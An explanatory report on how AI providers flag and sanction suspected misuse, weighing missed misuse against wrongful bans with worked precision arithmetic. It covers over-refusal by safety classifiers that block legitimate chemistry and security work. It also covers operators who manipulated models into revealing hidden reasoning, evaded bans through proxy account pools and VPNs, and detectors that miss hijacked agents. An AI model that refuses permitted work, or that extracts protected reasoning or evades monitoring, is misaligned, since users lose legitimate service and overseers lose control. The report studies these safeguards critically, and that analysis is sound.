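# Punishing suspected misuse of AI services and the cost of wrongly accusing ordinary users

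## What happens when an AI service suspects misuse

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) all forbid people from using their chatbots for fraud, attacks on computer systems and the sexual exploitation of children, among many other things. Their customers send far more messages than any staff could read, so the companies use software to pick out messages that may break the rules. A company may then do nothing, refuse to answer, warn the user, close the account or, in a few cases, call the police.

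A company can make the mistake of overlooking someone who is preparing a crime, or of locking out someone who has done nothing wrong. With any given detection software, reducing one kind of mistake generally means making more of the other.

### From a message to a decision

In an invented case, a woman is looking after her elderly father, who tells her he took his heart tablets twice this morning. She wants to know whether to call an ambulance, so she tells a chatbot about the double dose and then asks, "How many of these would it take to kill a man his age?" On its own, the question could also have come from someone planning a murder.

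Before any person sees the woman's message, it is scored by classifiers, which are models that score a message, conversation or account for signs of a given kind of misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models instructed or specially trained to detect particular violations. Several can run at once on the same conversation, each checking for a different harm, so the woman's question might score low for fraud and high for violence. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists further tools: blocklists, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files), models that reason about the content, and reports from other users.

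Suppose the violence classifier scores her question 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company flags everything above 0.8. A flag is a classifier's or reviewer's mark that something may break the rules, made before anyone has decided whether it does. The software may withhold the answer as soon as her message is flagged.

A person may then review the flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing intent. The reviewer can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review or dismiss it as low risk. A reviewer who read the previous message in the woman's conversation would see the double dose and dismiss the flag.

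A user who loses an account cannot assume that a person read the conversation first. OpenAI says on its moderation page only that its team "may review" flagged content. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* mentions a combination of automated systems and human review but does not specify which cases reach a human.

Suppose nobody did, or a hurried reviewer read only the one sentence, and the company decides that the woman broke its rule on violence. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that merits a ban. Google says it will notify users in the product or by email when it confirms a violation, while OpenAI says it "may notify" them with details and reasons.

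The last step is an appeal, in which the user asks the company to review its decision. Google puts an appeal link in the restriction notice. Anthropic asks banned users to log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and has warned that replies are taking longer than normal. The woman could explain about the tablets in an appeal to OpenAI, which promises to reverse its decision if her appeal succeeds.

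### The possible consequences

The measures open to a provider run roughly as follows, from the mildest to the gravest.

1. Blocked answer: the service withholds one reply, and the user can ask something else.
2. Ended conversation: the service closes or pauses the exchange, and the user can start another.
3. Weaker model: the service hands the request to a less capable model.
4. Warning: the provider tells the user that their activity seems to break the rules, and access continues.
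5. Suspension: the user loses access for a time, for instance while staff investigate.
6. Ban: the user loses access, and the provider means the loss to be permanent.
7. Ban of linked accounts or of an organisation: the provider also shuts the user's other accounts, or shuts out a whole company or team.
8. Report to the authorities: the provider passes information about the user to the police or another public body.

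When a safeguard blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Claude Fable models, Anthropic may pass the request to an older or less capable model. It uses Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for computer attack techniques. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Users of the Opus 5 models can turn switching off. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a blocked message then pauses the conversation until they edit it or send it to a less capable model themselves.

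OpenAI has a similar arrangement for some requests about cybersecurity and biology. It may tell users that a request needs additional safety checks and offer to retry it on a faster, possibly less capable model. OpenAI says this can depend on recent account activity as well as the request itself. Even a fairly mild measure can therefore rest partly on a judgement about the user. OpenAI may also temporarily limit access for developers who use its models through an API (the interface by which one program calls another) while it reviews suspicious cybersecurity activity. It concedes that legitimate security research may occasionally trigger this safeguard.

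A warning leaves the account working. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes it as a chance to adjust, though continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their entire account reach certain thresholds. A developer whose product serves thousands of people could therefore receive a warning for what some of those people typed.

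The most serious measures extend beyond a single account. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Anthropic can put an organisation "on hold" for unusual activity even when a member's own account is in good standing. Google can restrict a person's Google account, which for many people also holds their email, if they repeatedly violate its AI rules.

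### Why a sanction differs from a refusal

A sanction is any measure against a user or their account, while a refusal only withholds an answer to one request. The two need different justifications. A provider can refuse to state a lethal dose without believing anything bad about the user who asked, because someone else could use the same answer to do harm. To ban that user, the provider has to conclude that they meant harm, or at least that they broke a rule.

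A sanction also lasts beyond the request that prompted it. If the service mistakenly refuses her question, she can rephrase it, explain about her father or call a pharmacist, but a mistaken ban stops her from using the service at all, even for work unrelated to medicine. Anthropic still lets banned users log in to export their data, but it may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

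A user whose account is shut off may never learn the reason, whereas a user who is refused at least knows which message prompted the refusal. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *My OpenAI account is deactivated* (2025), a user reproduced the email that ended their access. It referred to "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted" but named neither the activity nor the rule. A developer in Kazakhstan reported in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* (2026) that OpenAI shut off their organisation on 30 March 2026, rejected an appeal in less than 24 hours and ruled out another, without ever citing a violation. Both reports are one-sided, and either user may have left something out, but they are still decent evidence that OpenAI has sent notices too vague for a user to know what to contest.

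### How to describe a classifier's mistakes

The woman with the heart tablets is a false positive, a user who was flagged but did not break the rule. Arguments about enforcement depend on how many such people there are. In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000 users, 20 of whom misuse it, and the provider runs a classifier over every account.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
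| Users who misuse the service | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Users who keep to the rules | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All users | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that misuse the service, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that the classifier flags, here 49 in 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 18 in 67, or about 27%.

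In this example, the false-positive rate is 5%, but nearly three-quarters of the flagged users are innocent. This is because 98% of all users keep to the rules, and even 5% of that group is more people than all the misusers flagged. People easily confuse the two figures and may suppose that a 5% false-positive rate means 95% of flagged users are guilty. The 49 innocent users who were flagged have not been punished yet. If reviewers look at each case and dismiss the mistaken flags, most of the 49 may never notice anything. If the provider bans on the flag alone, it issues 49 wrongful bans (bans on accounts whose users did not break the rule cited) in order to stop 18 misusers.

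A provider can measure false positives per message, per conversation or per account, and a rate that seems negligible per message can be large per person. If a classifier wrongly flags one innocent message in 1,000 and its errors occur at random, someone who sends 500 innocent messages has about a 39% chance of being flagged at least once.

### Other reasons for losing an account

Many people lose an account for reasons that have little to do with what they asked the AI. Anthropic may ban users for creating an account from an unsupported location, as well as for repeatedly violating its usage policy or breaching its terms of service. OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts lists improperly sharing an account or API key and failing to complete an identity check. OpenAI may also temporarily suspend an account to protect its owner if it suspects that someone has hijacked it.

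Age is another ground for disabling an account. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, while OpenAI requires them to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. The company gives customers in Italy 60 days to complete its age check before it disables their accounts. According to OpenAI's *My account was deactivated because I didn't verify my age in time*, users can remedy this by finishing the check, which a parent or guardian completes for those aged 13 to 17.

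Payment problems can also lead to penalties. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to downgrade or suspend a customer whose payment fails. They also require accurate billing information, so paying with a stolen card is a breach even if the conversations are harmless. Some bans concern the software a customer uses to connect. In a post titled *Appeal* on Google's developer forum, a user who had lost access to Gemini's developer tools suspected the cause was OpenClaw, a third-party program that had connected through a login meant for Google's own tools. The user was guessing from other people's posts and Google's policy.

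These cases look much alike from the outside. The forum user with the unexplained email was trying to open OpenAI's identity check when the page crashed, and the email arrived shortly afterwards. A misuse classifier, a fraud check or a fault in the verification system could have triggered it. OpenAI's appeal instructions also allow for different causes, asking users for the context of their activity, the dates of any suspected hijacking and the card details for any charges they do not recognise.

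Anthropic (2026) reports a single total of 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, and describes its enforcement as covering usage rules, contract terms and supported regions together. The total therefore doesn't show how many people a misuse classifier helped to ban, or how many of them were innocent.

### What the contracts allow

Everyone who opens an account accepts a contract that gives the provider wide power to close the account. Under its American terms, OpenAI may suspend or terminate access if it determines that the user breached the rules, that the law requires it, or that the person's use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) go further, allowing the company to suspend or terminate access at any time and without notice if it *believes* that the user has breached the terms. Anthropic owes no refund in that case,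 but if it drops a subscriber for another reason, it refunds the unused part of the fee for a plan bought on its website. A subscriber wrongly found in breach therefore loses money as well as access. Anthropic also reserves the right to report a user's inputs and outputs to the police at its sole discretion.

Google (2026) promises more in the American version of its general terms. Before it acts, it will give notice "when reasonably possible", describe its reason and let the user respond. Google can skip these steps if notice would cause harm or liability to anyone, break the law, or compromise an investigation or the security of its services. These exceptions are broad enough that a provider that suspects serious misuse could plausibly invoke at least one. A suspension or deletion for rule-breaking requires a material or repeated breach.

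A user who pursues a legal claim has little to gain under the American contracts. As far as the law permits, OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is $100 or six months' fees, and Google's is $200 or 12 months' fees. OpenAI also sends most disputes to private arbitration and rules out class actions, unless the user opts out of the arbitration terms within 30 days of opening the account.

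Users in Europe have somewhat better terms. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which also apply in Switzerland and the United Kingdom, require the company to be "acting reasonably and objectively" when it decides it has grounds to act. OpenAI also promises to make reasonable efforts to warn users before it terminates an account, so that they can export their data, unless it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage, that a warning would be inappropriate or that the law forbids one. Users can take disputes to their local courts.

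Google's terms for Denmark (2026) also accept local courts, and they require Google to reasonably believe that one of the exceptions applies before it withholds notice. They may be looser than the American terms on one point. The American terms let Google suspend a user whose conduct causes harm, while the Danish terms require only that Google reasonably believe it does.

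## What missed misuse and wrongful bans each cost

Misuse that a provider misses mostly harms people who have no contract with it, such as a firm whose network is hacked or a reader who believes a forged document. A wrongful ban harms the customer and anyone who relies on that customer's work. Neither harm is documented neutrally. Providers publish long reports about harm from misuse, while evidence about wrongful bans comes mostly from angry posts, status notices and the press.

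### What providers say their bans disrupted

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the Russians ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the resulting falsehoods spread widely enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them. The Iranians invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets.

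Such campaigns can also harm individuals. A pro-Russia operation that OpenAI banned in August had used real researchers' names for an Israel-based think tank, according to *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The Latin American campaign was serious, but ChatGPT seems to have played a fairly small part in it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. Much of what the fake research body published was apparently original work by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. A ban takes away the operators' writing assistant but leaves them with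 their staff and website.

*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) also reports that the operators used ChatGPT to update their bosses. This unexpectedly let OpenAI read what the operators believed they were achieving, publish the story and pass information to the authorities. The publicity may well have hurt the Russians more than losing the chatbot did. However, OpenAI could have done all this after finding the accounts, without closing them.

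OpenAI's other large case of the autumn concerned distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September, describes operators, active since at least early July, who manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing their protected reasoning, the working a model does before it answers, which customers do not normally see. The operators did not gain direct access to stored user conversations. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it did not offer hard evidence.

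The obvious victim here is OpenAI, which loses a commercial secret. The public may suffer too, because a copied model probably won't keep the original's safeguards and so could help people develop bioweapons or attack computer systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made this argument in February. OpenAI made a similar one in November and supported it with an experiment, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI trained one version of a base model on the full reasoning of a more capable model and another on only the summaries and answers that customers see. The version trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, which is decent evidence that training on stolen reasoning passes on hacking skill. Still, both companies would want to stop rivals from copying their models even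 if the copies were harmless.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, a public body that doesn't sell AI models, provides better evidence that misuse has victims. In November, it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had observed the rise since September and that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers use software originally designed for testing an organisation's defences. They reportedly used one such program, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October. These programs exploit old weaknesses, but they find them faster than human attackers do, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

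The agency's findings are strong evidence that these attacks do harm, but only weak evidence that banning more people would have prevented them. The agency attributes the falling costs largely to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so there is no account to close. Resellers depend on accounts with a provider, so bans can at least interrupt their business. The agency also says good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

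### How easily people get round a ban

Anthropic acknowledges that losing one account matters little to a determined customer. It accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large pools of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, so a single ban would have removed less than 0.005% of them.

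These accounts are hard to spot partly because the totals average out to roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says a prompt from such a campaign may look harmless by itself, but the pattern becomes clear when variations arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Some people abandon their accounts before anyone bans them. A Russian-speaking group that wanted help with malware used each ChatGPT account only once to improve its code, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors*. Banning such an account achieves nothing unless it leads investigators to the group's next account. Blocking a country has not kept determined users out either. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators in the October case used VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

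Others come back, like the Russian propaganda operation described in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), which the company disrupted in 2024 and which later tried to resume its work with new accounts. The operators used ChatGPT to write scripts and video prompts, then apparently made the videos with other companies' AI tools. A ban by one company does not stop anyone from using another company's model, and OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the people it disrupted increasingly seemed to use several models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats the point.

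The first disruption of Stop News may still have done some good. VIGINUM, a French government agency, noted that the operation used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports on it. But the operation wasn't very successful. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most popular post had four retweets. Its YouTube videos did better, with a total of about 255,000 views, though OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them more widely.

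OpenAI now tries to remove whole networks of accounts at once. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, so that people who copy its models get less material, pay more for it and work more slowly. This modest aim is believable, because a reseller that loses 20,000 accounts at once has to replace them before it can serve its customers again.

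However, network bans risk punishing customers who have not helped anyone copy a model. Proxy services mix distillation traffic with these customers' requests to make detection harder. Some of the customers may only have wanted cheaper access, or a way to use Claude in a country where Anthropic does not sell it, though they have probably broken the terms of service.

For distillation, changing the model may work better than banning people. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) that in OpenAI's internal tests, 54.0% of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra succeeded, compared with only 0.2% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attackers may find methods that the tests missed. Even so, a defence inside the model works equally well on new and old accounts, and OpenAI can use it without accusing anyone.

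Nearly all of this evidence concerns organised groups with money and a reason to persist. It is a poor guide to how someone like a jealous man who asks a chatbot how to track his former partner's phone would respond to a ban. He might give up, or he might open a rival chatbot five minutes later. Bans probably delay professionals and stop some amateurs, but threat reports are a poor source for estimating how many amateurs they stop.

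### What innocent users lose

Bans do the most harm to the people who obey them. A professional abuser can switch to a spare account, but a wrongly banned customer has none, and if she opens a new one she is evading the ban, which gives the provider a valid reason to remove her.

A ban can interrupt work across a whole company. On Friday 17 April 2026, Patricio Molina, chief executive of the Argentine company Belo, complained publicly that Anthropic had taken down the company's entire organisation, with more than 60 Claude accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), which relies largely on Molina's posts, reports that 60 employees could not do their usual work and had lost their conversation histories and everyday integrations. Access returned after about 15 hours. If each of the 60 lost a full eight-hour day, the company lost 480 hours of work, though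 some could presumably carry on more slowly without Claude.

It is unclear what triggered the ban. Anthropic's email mentioned a breach of its usage policy but gave no details. Tom's Hardware reports that the only apparent justification afterwards was a false positive, probably from an automated system, but does not identify who gave that explanation. One employee may have typed something that broke a rule, in which case Anthropic was right about that person but still shut out all of their colleagues.

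OpenAI, by contrast, has admitted to one batch of mistaken suspensions. In status updates from 5 June 2026, reproduced in Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), the company wrote that "an issue" had caused it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. The updates do not give the number of users affected or explain the issue, so it is unclear whether a misuse classifier was involved.

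Those updates also show that restoring access does not fix everything. OpenAI first reported a problem at 13:26 UTC and announced at 19:09 that it had restored access. Two hours later, it was still finding more affected users and dealing with the effects on their subscriptions and credits, so the suspension also affected money that customers had paid in advance. It did not close the incident until 06:16 the next morning.

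Users have alleged a second wave on 25 June, but the evidence for it is much weaker. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, cucumberEl, a subscriber of more than three years, said that OpenAI had suspended their account that day, four days after a renewal, and that every appeal had received an automated refusal. The post claimed that many others had reported the same. OpenAI's status page for that day, *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026), instead describes mistaken cancellations, in which users lose paid features but are not accused of anything.

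OpenAI may have described one fault badly, or there may have been two unrelated events. It is also possible that cucumberEl had broken a rule. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread and moved the matter to a private support case without confirming a mistake. A count of wrongful bans should include 5 June and treat 25 June as unresolved.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported a third set of complaints on 8 November in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). Users said their accounts had vanished, often without an email. Many of them had resold free credits, shared accounts or passed on access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through unofficial software. Others denied doing any of this, and some said they had only used the free version to read papers. OpenAI had made no public statement about the bans when the article appeared. The timing suggests that the bans may have been part of OpenAI's campaign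 against distillation, but that is only a guess. People who have lost accounts also have a reason to leave things out.

Some of them may have been innocent. 机器之心 lists their losses as prompts saved in old chats, the context of half-finished projects and material due to clients. A freelancer can buy access to another chatbot in minutes, but it won't have the six weeks of conversation in which she worked out what her client wanted.

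A ban for misuse is also an accusation, which can itself do harm. The same article mentions a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" and reinstated with an apology 11 days later. A researcher whose clients trust him with their networks might mind the accusation more than losing access for 11 days.

A mistaken ban by Google can do wider damage because so much else depends on a Google account. Sharma (2026) explains in *A Google account ban just went viral* that a programmer banned from Claude or Codex loses a coding tool, while one banned from Google can lose email, photos and the means of resetting passwords on other sites. On 28 November 2026, a developer called Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. He said Google had banned him while he was trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, its coding app. Many developers took this as proof that they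 could lose everything they kept with Google by subscribing to Gemini.

Google instead blamed automated systems that look for hijacked or abused accounts. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said AI use had nothing to do with it. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, since an interrupted identity check is the kind of event that might trigger an anti-hijacking system. Noah got his account back within a day, and he described it as a secondary one.

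Google also said that when people break the rules for Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service. This should reassure most users, though Google's policy still lets it restrict a repeat offender's whole account.

That same weekend, another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that Google had frozen his payments account. He said that trying to buy fried chicken with his phone had triggered the freeze. According to him, the freeze stopped his AdSense account, through which Google pays out advertising income, and this suspended his YouTube channel from the programme that lets creators earn money. He did not say that he had lost his whole Google account or that a chatbot was involved, but people confused the two cases as the story spread. Elon Musk wrote about people unable to buy food because Google had suspended their accounts at random.

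Andersen's complaint is useful to anyone who designs sanctions, although it doesn't involve suspected AI misuse. A problem with one purchase apparently cut off income from an unrelated activity. He argued that Google should block only the service where the problem lies instead of the entire account.

The best-documented cases may make wrongful bans look shorter than they usually are. Molina and Noah both regained access within a day, but both had attracted a lot of publicity, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind had publicly promised a fix after Noah's post spread. Tom's Hardware found many users who claimed they had been filling in Anthropic's appeal form for months without result. Even if some of these claims are false, they suggest that people without an audience wait longer.

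Wrongful bans also frighten customers who have not lost anything. After Noah's post, the programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered using a Google model again, and Steve Ruiz, who founded the drawing software company Tldraw, said he was "terrified" of using his Gemini subscription. Only a few well-known developers made these remarks, during a heated weekend, and some of them may already be using Gemini again. Others suggested opening a throwaway Google account before trying a new Gemini model. If many honest people took that advice, Google would find it harder to tell them apart from people who open spare accounts to get around a ban.

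## How sure a provider should be before it acts

Missed misuse and wrongful bans both do harm, so a provider needs to know how likely it is that a flagged user broke a rule, and how likely that has to be before a ban does more good than harm. A classifier's error rate alone is not enough to answer either question, though people often quote it as if it answered both.

### Why most flags can be wrong

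Suppose a service has 10 million users and 1 in 10,000 of them misuses it, which makes 1,000 misusers and 9,999,000 innocent users. A classifier flags 95% of the misusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent users, so it flags 950 misusers and 9,999 innocent users. Of those 10,949 flags, 950 are correct, a precision of about 9%. A provider that banned everyone the classifier flagged would ban more than ten innocent users for each misuser.

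The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

If the classifier caught all 1,000 misusers, precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%, because the 9,999 mistaken flags would remain. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to 49%.

The base rate matters just as much. If 1 in 100 accounts misused the service, 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Estimates of the base rate vary widely, partly because people count different things. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring software, uses roughly 8% as the share of real-world queries that are malicious. At that rate, 99% of the classifier's flags would be correct. But one person can send many malicious queries, so the share of accounts that misuse the service may be much lower than 8%. People who want help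 with nerve gas are presumably far rarer than 1 in 10,000.

A provider can't find the base rate by counting flags. In the example, that would give 10,949 misusers instead of 1,000. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 0.1% of the items on a platform break a rule, the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, and roughly half of all detections are false. A provider could instead have careful reviewers label a random sample of accounts, but a sample of 10,000 would contain only one misuser on average. It would do better to sample suspicious-looking accounts more heavily and then correct the estimate for that.

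Tests of real detectors show the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software that looks for AI agents an attacker has taken over. One detector scores a random attack above a random innocent case about 88% of the time. But when 2% of cases are attacks and the threshold is set low enough to aim for 80% of them, it raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.4%. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) reports a similar problem with large language models used as judges. It tests whether they can spot hidden manipulation in a model's answers, and GPT-4.1's precision falls sharply when only 5% of cases are manipulative.

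### How errors build up over an account's life

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of innocent messages, or 1 in 2,000. An innocent user who sends eight messages every working day will send about 2,000 in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier flags this user at least once that year is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If a provider banned people only after three flags, an innocent user would still have about an 8% chance of reaching three in that year. Among 10 million such users, roughly 800,000 would be banned, compared with 1,000 misusers. A provider can tell little from three flags without knowing how many messages the person sent.

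If errors were independent, only about one innocent user in 9 million would collect ten flags in 2,000 messages by chance, so the provider could be fairly confident that something was wrong if it saw that many.

Errors are not independent, however, because some people's everyday work resembles misuse. The average of 0.05% could come from a service where the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the messages from one innocent user in 100 and none from the rest. The users it wrongly flags would average 100 flags a year each. A toxicologist in this group would look like the worst offender on the service. Her hundredth flag adds almost no evidence to the first, because the classifier is repeating the same mistake about her subject.

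Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a much harder test. At the GPQA rate, a chemist who asked 20 such questions a week would get about five false flags.

Chemists' everyday questions to chatbots differ from exam questions, so the rate at which they are flagged is probably different too. Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. In a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on the exam questions, so today's may do better,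 but specialists can still expect more flags than the average user.

Computer security has the same difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. They also somewhat resemble ordinary programming requests, which are even more common.

Long tasks also give a classifier more chances to be wrong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, warns that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security.

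According to the same post, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts "assessed as higher risk". This is sensible if the assessment is sound, because misuse is more common among people who have misused the service before. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it assesses accounts. If earlier flags count towards the assessment, a security engineer's first few false positives could lead to more refusals, which might make her look even riskier.

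### What error rates developers have published

Published error rates are hard to compare because they count different things. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which would have made the service almost unusable. Sharma and colleagues had built it to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and had accepted many false positives in return. The later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so chance alone could have changed the figure a good deal.

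A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a new system, measured over a month of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a "shadow deployment", in which a system scores traffic without affecting users. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of real queries, so most of the fall from the earlier 0.38% to 0.05% probably comes from differences in thresholds or traffic. The new system improved more clearly on security, with testers finding serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per query.

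The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so the share of innocent queries that the system refuses should be no higher than about 0.05%. But a low refusal rate doesn't guarantee high precision. The system refuses 5 queries in every 10,000. If only 1 in 10,000 seeks help with a weapon, at most one of those five refusals can be correct, so precision can't exceed 20%.

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI published in November 2026, is designed to detect people using an AI agent to attack computer systems. A probe is a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity as it works, which takes far less computing power than having a second large model read the text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested it on records of complete sessions, called traces, which they divided into chunks containing a single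 request, action or explanation. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless traces in a validation set. With that threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks in a separate test.

The 93.1% and the 5% have different units, so they don't belong together in the precision formula. On complete traces, the probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.44% of the harmless ones. Alfano and colleagues limited errors per trace because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

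| Source | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 points | Extra refusals in a random sample of Claude.ai conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | 3.4% | Extra blocks on WildChat users' chemistry queries |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.05% | Refusals, right or wrong, among all queries to one Claude model |
| Alfano and colleagues | 5.44% | False flags on harmless traces in the main test |
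| Alfano and colleagues | 0.56% | False flags on ordinary coding sessions |
| Alfano and colleagues | 5.73% | False flags on single harmless requests about cybersecurity |

The probe's three rates all come from the same threshold. The probe wrongly flags security requests about ten times as often as coding sessions, even though a session can be much longer than a request. A provider that tested it only on programmers would badly underestimate how often it wrongly flags security staff.

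Even the low flag rate for coding sessions leaves most flags wrong if attacks are rare. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were an attack and the probe caught 94.1% of them, only 1.7% of its flags would be correct, or about 59 false flags for each correct one. Alfano and colleagues also tried a stricter threshold, at which the probe flagged only 0.09% of coding sessions. About 8% of flags would then be correct, but the probe would catch only 80.2% of harmful traces. The 0.09% is a rough estimate because it comes from just three sessions out of 3,217.

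Any false-positive rate depends on the accuracy of the labels used to measure it. A language model had labelled the probe's test data, and when Alfano and colleagues compared chunks that the probe had flagged in harmful traces with their labels, many seemed to contain harmful content after all. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct.

These figures all come from the companies that built the systems, and the available independent tests cover other products. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with six general language models, all now old. They flagged between 0.0% and 18.9% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard, the detector with no false positives, also missed almost every directly worded harmful request. Mariaccia and colleagues could not test the systems that large AI companies use on their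 own customers.

None of these rates is measured per account, so they help to estimate how often a service will interrupt an innocent person, but not how often it will ban one.

### How probable misuse must be

Even with a good estimate of the probability that a flagged user is guilty, a provider still has to decide whether it is high enough. Call this probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of sanctioning an innocent user, and C_FN the cost of leaving a misuser alone. A ban does harm if the user is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the account open does harm if the user is guilty, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The ban is better when the first cost is smaller than the second, which works out as:

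p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

For ordinary spam, suppose a wrongful ban costs the user $500 in lost work and time, while a spammer left alone does another $50 of damage. The threshold for a ban is then 500 ÷ 550, or 91%. The classifier with a precision of 9% is far below that, so the provider shouldn't ban anyone for spam based on the classifier's flag alone.

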